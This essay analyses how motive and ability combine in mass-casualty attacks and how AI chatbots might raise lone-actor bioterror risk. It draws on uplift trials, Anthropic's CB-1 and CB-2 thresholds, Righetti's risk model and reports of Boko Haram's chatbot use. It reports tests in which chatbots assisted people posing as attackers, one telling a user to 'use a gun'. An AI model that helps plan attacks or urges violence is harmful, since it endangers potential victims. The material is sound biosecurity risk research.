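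Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised an early version of this concern in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He pointed out that twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had required rare materials, secret information or large-scale facilities, and he expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge. He remarked that the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy was crediting luck rather than selection. Kaczynski was highly educated, and disciplined enough to post bombs for 17 years, so his case shows that ability and the wish to kill can occur together.

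Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the argument about selection explicitly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes the kind of person who could release a plague as someone with a doctorate, a promising career and a stable personality, who would need "pure malice, intense grievance, or instability" to want to do it. He says a disturbed loner may well want to kill, but can manage only something like a school shooting. Amodei thinks ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated", and fears that AI will break this correlation by guiding unskilled people through the work. He does not measure the correlation. The attackers he names, including Kaczynski and Ivins, are exceptions to it, and he argues that they became famous because people like them are so rare.

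### How the link affects the number of attackers

If motive and ability are related, multiplying their averages gives the wrong number of attackers. The number of people expected to attempt an attack and succeed in a given year is:

expected number = N × (mean intent × mean ability + covariance)

N is the size of the population. A person's intent is the chance that they would attack in a given year if they had the means, and their ability is the chance that they would succeed if they tried. The covariance is positive if willing people tend to be more able than average, negative if they tend to be less able, and zero if the two traits are unrelated.

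In an invented population of ten million, 100 people are willing and 10,000 are able. If the traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If able people are only a tenth as willing as the average person, it is 0.01:

10,000,000 × (0.00001 × 0.001 − 0.000000009) = 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01

The table shows how the expected number changes as the skill spreads. It also gives the figures for a population in which people with the skill are ten times as willing as average.

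| | Number of able people | Expected attackers if able people are a tenth as willing | Expected attackers if able people are ten times as willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 more people train in the usual way | 20,000 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 10,000 people gain the skill at random | 20,000 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Everyone gains the skill | 10,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

If giving the skill to 10,000 random people doubles the number who are able to attack, the expected number of attackers rises elevenfold when the people already trained are unusually unwilling to attack, but by only a tenth when they are unusually willing. The effect of a skill spreading to a few more people therefore depends heavily on the sign of the covariance between willingness and ability.

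The negative correlation between skill and the desire for mass death matters much less when almost everyone gains the skill. Universal access raises the expected number of attackers from 0.01 to 100, a factor of 10,000. Removing the correlation accounts for a factor of ten, and the original rarity of the skill accounts for the remaining factor of 1,000. Amodei's warning therefore depends mainly on how many people want mass death but are unable to cause it, and it doesn't require a negative correlation.

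A dangerous skill is unlikely to spread at random, because the people who want to use it have the most reason to look for it. A tool with only 100 users would add 100 attackers if those users were the 100 people willing to attack.

### Educated militants

Research on militants seems to contradict the idea that people who want mass death tend to be less able to cause it. In Bergen and Pandey's sample of jihadists, everyone who had masterminded an attack had a degree. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog studied 335 militants, including jihadists and extremists of the left and right, and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had been to university.

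Amodei replies that these findings reflect which attackers succeed. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a difficult attack, and 100 of them are graduates. If half of the graduates succeed but only one in 100 of the others does, 50 graduates and nine non-graduates will succeed. About 85 percent of the successful attackers will then have a degree, compared with 10 percent of everyone who wanted to attack.

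Bergen and Pandey's sample is open to this objection because it covers only people involved in major attacks, such as those of 11 September 2001. These attacks need capable planners, and groups can choose the most capable of their volunteers. The objection is weaker for Gambetta and Hertog's sample, which is broader. But groups may recruit engineers for their skills, and the number of engineers would then depend on what the groups need as well as on who wants to join.

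If Amodei is right, people who carry out simpler attacks should be less educated or less able on average. The evidence for this is thin. Righetti reports that serial killers in one American database had an average IQ of 94.5, compared with a national average of 98. The database covers only killers whom investigators identified, so it may leave out some of the cleverest.

### People who already have the means

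A more direct test of the claim is how often people who can already kill hundreds do so. Airline pilots are one such group, though they need long training and have a good deal to lose. Righetti counts six murder-suicides by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024. With about 333,000 pilots in the world, that is one case per three million pilots a year. His figures for public mass shootings in the United States from 1976 to 2018 imply one shooting per 66 million adults a year. A pilot was therefore about 22 times as likely to crash an airliner deliberately as an American adult was to carry out a public mass shooting.

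Six cases are too few for a precise rate, and a suicidal pilot may not care whether the passengers die. A pilot also needs to stay resolved for only minutes to crash an aircraft, while most mass shootings take some preparation. Even so, the comparison suggests that when the means are immediately available, a good career and a stable life offer less protection than Amodei supposes.

Righetti also assumes that expertise in biology makes people more likely to try to cause an epidemic. He estimates that 0.3 in every million people with laboratory doctorates in biology would spend at least a month in a given year trying to do so, compared with 0.03 in every million science and engineering graduates. He reasons that biologists are more likely to know that such an attack is an option and have a better chance of succeeding. About 150,000 people worldwide have such a doctorate and enough money for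 the equipment, so his rate implies one attempt among them every 22 years. Ivins is the only known case that comes close, but anthrax does not spread from person to person.

The two views may be compatible, because Amodei is writing about the wish to kill a huge number of people, while Righetti estimates attempts with a particular weapon. An angry person with no scientific training is unlikely to try to engineer a virus, however many people they want to kill. Attempts would therefore be concentrated among experts even if experts were no more likely than anyone else to want mass death. A count of past attempts also leaves out people who would try only if the weapon were easier to make.

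### How many people want mass death

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a large enough population will always contain people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual". He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and expects that people would soon destroy many cities. In a later article quoted by Mind Matters (2021), Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe list possible motives, including ideological hatred, revenge, extortion and delusions. They conclude that any sufficiently easy tool of mass destruction is virtually certain to devastate civilisation.

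The argument is convincing if nearly everyone has the tool. Suppose one in a billion adults who have it would use it in a given year. If five billion adults have it, about five will use it each year, and the chance that nobody does is under 1 percent. But if only 100,000 people have it, the average wait for the first use is 10,000 years. Bostrom allows for this by noting that a more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use.

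Another philosopher, Émile Torres, has studied people with omnicidal beliefs, which favour killing all or most of humanity. In Righetti's summary, these people include apocalyptic believers who hope to destroy the world to save it, misanthropes who hate humanity or want to end all suffering, and radical environmentalists who want far fewer humans. Torres describes 15 cases, but Righetti considers only about three of them close to an epidemic terrorist: Kaczynski, Aum's chief biologist, and Eric Harris, a Columbine school shooter who built explosives and wrote about his hatred of humans.

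Many more people express such beliefs than act on them. From the size of online communities, Righetti guesses that 450,000 Americans might endorse a belief that could justify causing an epidemic. He assumes that 2 to 8 percent of them hold a violent version of it. Of that group, he assumes that between one in 600,000 and one in 6,000 would commit violence each year, and that 10 to 50 percent of those who did would try to cause an epidemic. His median estimate is one attempt in the United States every ten years, with a 90 percent range from one every 180 years to nearly two a year.

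One estimate of how many people who support human extinction would act on that view relies mainly on evidence from jihadist and far-right extremism. About 8 percent of American Muslims told pollsters that suicide bombing in defence of Islam can be justified, which would amount to roughly 185,000 people. Yet there were only 24 jihadist attacks in the United States between 2004 and 2019. A poll that found widespread support for human extinction would therefore be weak evidence that many people would try to bring it about.

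Righetti also estimates intent from the frequency of comparable events, which he calls reference classes. Between 1993 and 2024, there were 13 recorded cases of people seeking a biological agent other than a toxin. Of those whose education is known, at least half had a degree. His estimate for the roughly 21 million science and engineering graduates with enough money is therefore about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He gets a higher figure, 0.1 per million, from plots to assassinate American presidents, another rare and ambitious crime.

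The higher figure appears to come from an arithmetic mistake. Righetti counts 32 plots since the Second World War, in an adult population that averaged about 175 million. Over nearly 80 years, that is one plot a year per 430 million adults, or about 0.002 per million, and his appendix gives almost the same rate. In the main text, however, he divides all 32 plots by 400 million. After correcting this, the range across the two reference classes is about 0.002 to 0.01 per million.

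His overall estimates also conflict. In the appendix, he concludes that about one person in a billion (0.001 per million) would make a serious attempt in a given year. In the main text, he uses 0.03 per million for science and engineering graduates, which is 30 times as high. For 20 million graduates, the lower rate implies one attempt every 50 years and the higher rate implies six every decade. The higher rate is also about twice his rate for public mass shootings, although he expects epidemic terrorism to be at least ten times rarer. Unrecorded attempts might justify a higher figure, but nobody knows how many there are.

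Experts disagree even more widely. Righetti and his colleagues asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, what share of people would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create a biological weapon that could kill more than 10,000. The typical answer was about one in 100,000 for people with relevant expertise and one in 10 million for others. Answers for the group with expertise ranged from one in 30,000 to one in 30 million, though two respondents gave figures as high as one in 1,000. If the typical answer for that group were right, the 150,000 biologists with enough money would make more than one attempt a year, far more than the public record shows.

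### Does difficulty hide the wish?

People may make few attempts partly because they think success would be hard. Righetti distinguishes between telling a pollster that a pandemic would be good, pressing a button to start one, and working for a month to cause one. His estimates concern the last group. If a weapon became very easy to make, the number of people who would press the button would matter more. That number must be at least as large as the number who would do the work, and could be much larger.

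He gives the example of someone who thinks a weapon would take a year to build and have a 1 percent chance of working. On average, each success would require 100 years of work. If the weapon took three months and had a 20 percent chance of working, each success would require only 15 months. The second project would be far more attractive, even to someone who wanted to kill no more strongly than before. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft as weapons because it was so large and complex, but they eventually approved it.

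Making a weapon easier to obtain can also give people a new reason to act. An extortionist may not want anyone to die, but may threaten a city if having access to the weapon makes the threat credible. A count of people who want mass death would not include this person.

The main argument against the idea that many people want to cause mass death and are held back only by difficulty is that easier weapons already exist. In the United States, someone who wants to kill dozens of strangers can often get a gun, yet there were fewer than four public mass shootings a year between 1976 and 2018. If there were many such people, many of them should already be using guns. The low number of shootings is good evidence that few people will kill strangers face to face when they will probably die or go to prison. It is weaker evidence about how many would attack if they had a weapon they could use from a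 distance without being identified.

Amodei acknowledges that people who can make a biological weapon may not use it, because it might infect them, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. But he replies that tastes in violence change, noting that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common, without any new technology to explain the change. The serial-killer database that Righetti uses supports part of this, with 768 killers in the 1980s and 117 in the early 2010s, although better policing could also have contributed to the fall.

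But publicity about a method doesn't always create interest in it. COVID-19 showed the world how much harm a virus could do, yet research that Righetti cites found no apparent increase in the importance that al-Qaeda and Islamic State gave to biological weapons. The pandemic did not make such weapons easier to build, however, and the research does not cover lone attackers.

### How many people would persist

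People who would give up after a month cannot make a weapon that takes a year. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to put in at least one month of effort, 32 percent would put in three months, 16 percent six months, 8 percent a year and 4 percent two years. The share is roughly one divided by the number of months, so it halves each time the required effort doubles.

These figures are rough. In case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes, between 5 and 45 percent of attackers persisted for a year, depending on how the cases were interpreted. The case studies probably overstate persistence, since people who gave up early are less likely to have left a record. The median answer in the survey was about 5 percent. Righetti also checked the pattern against how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He estimates that 2 to 30 percent of attackers would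 persist for a year.

Persistence also links motive to ability, because people who keep trying have more time to learn. The median survey respondent thought a science graduate would have a 0.8 percent chance of making a virus in a laboratory after three months, 3.5 percent after six months and 7 percent after a year. Righetti calculates that the few who persist for at least a year would account for 63 percent of the successes. Motive and ability may therefore be positively related among people who try, even if they are negatively related in the population as a whole.

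If the work took three months instead of twelve, about four times as many people would finish it. Those who give up could still turn to an easier weapon, and Righetti suggests that the availability of easier weapons may be why so few would persist. Amodei accepts that most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work, but points out that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have put in great effort.

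Multiplying the 8 percent by the estimates of intent gives very different results. If 0.03 per million of 20 million graduates start each year, one will persist for a full year about every 20 years. If only 0.001 per million start, one will do so about every 600 years.

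## Whether AI changes attackers' ability, their intent or both

The number of people who would persist with a difficult weapon depends on how difficult it is, and AI could change that difficulty. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models trained on huge amounts of text, can explain a procedure, suggest what went wrong and keep answering questions in ordinary language for months. Their effect on an attacker's ability is called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using the other tools available. A correct answer gives no uplift to someone who would have found it just as easily with a search engine.

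AI could also affect intent, by persuading people to kill or by making an attack seem more achievable. The evidence on ability is much better, because researchers can give volunteers a harmless laboratory task and see who finishes it, but they cannot ethically try to make anyone want to kill.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus. Righetti, whose estimates of intent appear above, is a co-author. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the filters that normally block dangerous questions switched off, and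 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without a teacher, using a virus that does not cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance, and so few people in either group succeeded that the trial cannot rule out a large benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

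Specialists and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, overestimating both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask similar people how likely an amateur is to make a biological weapon.

The AI group did better on several smaller measures. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping living cells healthy, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Across the later tasks, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might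 have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The same model gives a ratio of about 1.3 for completing all three central tasks, with a similarly wide range.

AI did not help more partly because beginners could not tell when it was wrong. In the DNA assembly task, chatbots often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more because they can recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next. Participants who used the chatbots more heavily did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

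The trial paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, so it measured ability with effort held roughly constant. Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the other group left early or missed too many sessions, so AI had no visible effect on whether participants kept going. Someone planning an attack works unpaid and in secret, and early progress might matter much more to whether they continue.

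Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would get none of this help, so the success rates probably overstate what beginners could do alone. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, and companies have since released more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

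### Developers' findings on newer models

AI companies assess each new model before releasing it, so their conclusions are more up to date than those of any long trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the second, CB-2, if it can effectively replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks published on 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model has passed CB-1 but concludes, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2.

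Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same two conclusions about that model. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that disqualified the earlier model from CB-2. Anthropic released it with additional biological safeguards.

The second threshold was already a close call by June, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* described the finding that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the June and September findings may not have used exactly the same standard. By contrast, Anthropic thought that its weaker Claude Sonnet 5, released the same year, would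 give limited help to people otherwise unable to develop such weapons.

Anthropic's findings are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved with models from 2025, while Anthropic judged what its 2026 models could do for people with some technical background. But "meaningfully help" could describe an increase in someone's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent or from 10 to 60 percent, and these would have very different consequences.

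The trial also gives a reason for caution about developers' tests, because models that scored well on written biology questions gave beginners much less practical help than their scores suggested. Anthropic's assessments include some tests with people as well as automated ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding, encourages the company to expand its tests with people, develop new ones with other organisations and commission independent risk assessments. Independent checks are more valuable when Anthropic finds that a model is below a threshold, because the company has a commercial interest in releasing its models. Its finding that a model has crossed CB-1 is easier to trust, because that finding gives the company a reason to accept costly restrictions.

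In an earlier trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A trial like this can show whether AI helps someone write a better plan, but not whether they could carry it out. The institute listed no human uplift trial at the six other companies it examined.

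The findings on experts and beginners complicate Amodei's concern about disturbed loners. If AI helps skilled people most, it does less than he fears to replace years of training. It would do more for people who already have that training, and he and Righetti disagree about whether those people are unusually unwilling to attack.

### What attackers have used AI for

Trials and company assessments show what AI could do for an attacker. The best evidence of how attackers have used it comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who studied the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, who said both of the group's main factions used AI to help with weapons, plan operations, avoid detection and review past missions.

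Juelich told AFP that the militants' use of AI went well beyond a few curious commanders. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, they had dedicated AI units and organised training, some of it from foreigners who demonstrated chatbots on a projector. One former fighter explained the appeal to Juelich: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026).

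AI did not always provide that accuracy. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. This is an extreme case of the "false affordance" that Glazzard and colleagues warn about.

The interviews are good evidence that an organised group adopted AI, but they do not show whether AI made its attacks deadlier. Boko Haram made bombs long before chatbots existed, and its members also relied on the internet and experienced fighters. To estimate how much AI helped, researchers would need to compare the group's attacks with those of a similar group that did not use it. The accounts may also be out of date, since ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024.

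Individuals have used chatbots too. Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, gives two examples in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*. Police described the Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Only the bomber died. In February 2026 a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before the attack. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports eight dead and at least 25 injured at the school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Many school shooters have killed as many people without AI, so the alleged use of ChatGPT is little evidence that it made this attack deadlier.

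Researchers can also study misuse by putting attackers' questions to the models directly. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorists' use of the internet, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist activity. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that 32 percent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. The organisation regards its results as a minimum, because it asked only single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of use it had identified. A persistent user might well get more. But a usable answer does not necessarily give uplift, which also depends on what the person could have found elsewhere and whether they could act on the answer.

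All the attacks in this record were conventional. Juelich says that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. The clearest sign of possible biological misuse involves people who already had scientific skills. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development." Much legitimate research on diseases might also support a weapon, so this description does not establish that the scientists wanted one.

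The public record of cases is also incomplete. Police may never examine the chat history of someone who gave up, and a user who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with a company. Failures are the most likely to be missing, as with Aum's unnoticed biological attacks.

### Persuasion and the wish to kill

AI can change what people think, and sometimes what they do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive than these experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

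AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The donations show that AI can influence what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire. But giving to a children's charity is legal, inexpensive and widely admired, and the study did not measure violence. An advantage that comes from supplying more facts may also matter less to someone deciding whether to kill. A change of opinion would rarely be enough by itself to lead to violence, since far more people tell pollsters that violence can be justified than ever commit it.

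Even so, a tiny effect could matter, because so few people want to cause mass death. Suppose one person in a million has that wish, and chatbots create it in one more out of every five million users. The number of users with that wish would then rise by a fifth, but a study with 7,000 participants would have only about one chance in 700 of including anyone affected. Experiments of the usual size therefore could not detect such an effect, so a failure to find one would not be reassuring, but the possibility of an effect is not evidence that it exists.

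To test for manipulation, Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training plan and run a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic reports that the model's score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between capable models. Real people may be harder to influence, and the test did not involve recruiting them to violence.

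Some chatbots have encouraged violence with no skilled propagandist involved. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as teenagers planning attacks. IBTimes UK reports that eight assisted and one platform encouraged violence in seven test conversations. It told one user to "use a gun" on the head of a health insurance company. The test shows what a chatbot might write to an angry person but not how that person would respond, since the testers did not intend to attack anyone.

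The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, worries that a user can quickly go from "a vague violent impulse to a more detailed, actionable plan". That could involve all three explanations for deadlier attacks. Encouragement might strengthen the motive, instructions might add capability, and suggesting a method might spread it as news of an earlier attack does. These effects would be hard to separate using a record of the conversation. By the time someone asks a chatbot how to carry out an attack, they usually have some wish to do it, so evidence that AI created the wish would have to come from earlier conversations. A chatbot might also talk someone out of violence, and that person would be unlikely to appear in records of attacks.

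AI could increase the number of attempted attacks without persuading anyone that killing is right, because people are more likely to attempt something that looks achievable. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without AI became more confident between the second and eighth weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. This hints that an inexperienced attacker might start an ambitious project because he overestimates the help he will get. That mistake could save lives if he fails and would otherwise have used a gun, but it could lead to many deaths if only the difficulty had deterred him and he learns enough to succeed.

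### Conventional or biological attacks

Researchers who expect AI to help mainly with conventional attacks can cite past attacks as evidence. Brobst argues that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and that many attacks fail through technical incompetence and poor logistics, both of which AI can help attackers overcome. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and AI systems acting against human wishes, and pay too little attention to terrorists' ordinary use of their products.

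As a rough calculation, suppose half of all attacks kill nobody, as in the NCTC's data, and AI enables a tenth of those to kill as many people as the average deadly attack. Total deaths would rise by 10 percent without any more attackers or attacks. The real increase would probably be smaller, because some attackers do not intend to kill anyone.

Brobst also compares pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people and the Oklahoma City bombers 168, while the San Bernardino attackers killed 14 and the Islamic State team in Paris killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the kind of knowledge that AI provides. Both the Boston and Oklahoma City bombers had written instructions, but the Oklahoma City bombers also had military training. The San Bernardino attackers were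 a married couple, whereas Islamic State sent several coordinated teams of trained attackers willing to die, which a chatbot cannot supply even if it can help plan an attack.

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that safety assessments overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. They point to people who did complex technical work without formal expertise, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. They think written guidance can convey more of the necessary skill than these assessments assume, and they found that models available in 2024 could already give such guidance accurately.

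The results from Hong and colleagues partly support them. More than half of the beginners with only the internet managed cell culture, which many people had assumed required a teacher. So some of the skill that experts call tacit is easier to learn than they think. But very few participants completed the three central tasks, so accurate guidance evidently does not ensure that a beginner can follow it.

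In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues found that much of the research was speculative or used weak methods, and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. If Anthropic is right that its recent models can meaningfully help people make known weapons, that conclusion no longer applies to the most capable systems. Their criticism of the research holds up better. Hong and colleagues have since run the kind of practical trial that was missing, but its results are imprecise and already dated.

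The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because AI would affect conventional and biological attacks differently. In much of the world, someone who wants to kill several people with a car, a knife or a gun can already do so. AI therefore cannot add much to the number of people able to carry out such attacks, though it may make their attacks more reliable or deadlier. Hardly anyone outside a government can make an effective biological weapon, so there is far more room for that number to grow. Whichever side is right, one would expect the record to contain only conventional attacks at first, because attackers tend to use new tools to improve the methods they already know.

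Boko Haram wants to kill, has organised training in AI and, according to some former members, once considered deadlier weapons. Juelich treats this as a warning. The chatbots its members used could already discuss biology and chemistry, so access to a chatbot was not enough to produce such a weapon. The interviews do not establish whether the group lacked the laboratory skills or had little reason to switch from guns and bombs that already worked.

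## How threat models of AI-enabled attacks treat motive and ability

A threat model sets out who might attack, how they would do it, what obstacles they would face and how much harm would follow. Tests of AI usually cover only part of this. Peppin and colleagues describe two examples in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). In one, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to help plan a biological attack. In the other, RAND researchers randomly assigned 45 participants to use the internet with or without a chatbot, and found that the chatbot did not significantly improve their plans. Both studies asked volunteers to act as attackers, so they measured only what people could do if they were already willing to attack.

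Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, includes both ability and motive. It estimates what a given test result would mean for the annual risk of an epidemic, and it covers only individuals and very small groups who try to build a virus. Righetti chose them because AI could make the most difference to people who would probably fail today. One assessment he cites puts the chance of success at 0 to 5 percent for novices, 40 to 50 percent for moderately capable groups and 55 to 75 percent for highly skilled individuals. This choice of attackers leaves out organisations like Aum Shinrikyo and Boko Haram, whose wish to kill is much easier to establish than that of a hypothetical lone attacker.

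### Righetti's six parameters

The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could build a known virus in a working laboratory. O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. R is the share of capable people who would spend at least a month trying in a given year. E is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the average death toll if it does. L and O describe ability, and R describes motive.

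Righetti puts E at 20 percent and D at 2.5 million, which he bases on natural epidemics. The other values differ between three groups. Where AI changes a value, the table shows the value before and after the change. The last row is calculated from the other rows.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
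| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million capable people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable people | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |

Righetti's summary table labels the operational figures as the share of people who would be caught, but the body of his report uses them as success rates. This section also treats them as success rates.

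The values after the arrows assume that AI has crossed two thresholds. AI crosses the "Lab Coach" threshold if a randomised trial finds that it enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to build an influenza virus within three months. It crosses the "Ops Coach" threshold if graduates using it can, in two weeks, write an attack plan that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only internet access scored about 3.5.

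The second threshold has no visible effect on the numbers because operational success stays the same in every group. Righetti reasons that the few graduates who can build a virus today must be unusually capable or determined, and so would also be good at the practical side of an attack. Graduates who could build one only with AI would be more ordinary, but he assumes that help with planning would roughly make up for this.

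In Righetti's simulation, crossing both thresholds without new safeguards raises the annual chance of a lone-actor epidemic from 0.15 percent (90 percent interval, 0.02 to 1.4 percent) to 1.05 percent (0.15 to 12.75 percent). The two intervals overlap considerably. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000). Righetti's summary on GovAI's website gives a smaller rise in the annual chance, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

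The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians across many simulations, a few of which produce enormous death tolls. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the intervals suggest, the mean is about four times the median in both cases. A government comparing this risk with other causes of death should arguably use the mean.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 percent (0.01 to 1) to 0.6 percent (0.1 to 3.3), and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). These estimates only modestly support Righetti's figures, because the reviewers had read his estimates and reasoning first. Even so, they disagreed with one another so much that some of their ranges for the same parameter did not overlap.

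In another scenario, AI also helps to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. The number of capable people and their attempt rates do not change, but a release becomes more likely to spread and kills more people if it does. Righetti's estimate then rises to 1.3 percent a year and 52,000 expected deaths.

### How much of the rise comes from ability

The table's rounded values allow a rough estimate of how much of the increase comes from ability and how much from motive. The results below come from simple arithmetic and differ somewhat from those of Righetti's simulation, which draws each value from a range.

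At the start, the three groups together make 0.0087 capable attempts a year, or about one every 115 years. One release in five causes an epidemic, so the annual chance of one is about 0.17 percent. The other figures come from changing only laboratory success, only attempt rates, or both.

| Annual chance of an epidemic | Attempt rates unchanged | Attempt rates raised |
|---|---|---|
| Ability unchanged | 0.17% | 0.23% |
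| Ability raised | 0.81% | 1.38% |

Greater ability alone adds 0.64 percentage points, and higher attempt rates alone add 0.05. Together they add 1.20, which is 0.51 more than the sum of their separate effects. More than two fifths of the increase therefore occurs only if people become both more able and more willing to try.

Ability has the larger effect partly because Righetti assumes that it changes more. He raises graduates' laboratory success elevenfold but only doubles their attempt rate, reasoning that more people might try if they knew AI would help them. The doubling is his judgement rather than a result from data. He also tests larger changes, separately and together. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if their attempt rate rises to one per million, about 33 times its starting value. They exceed 100,000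 if both happen.

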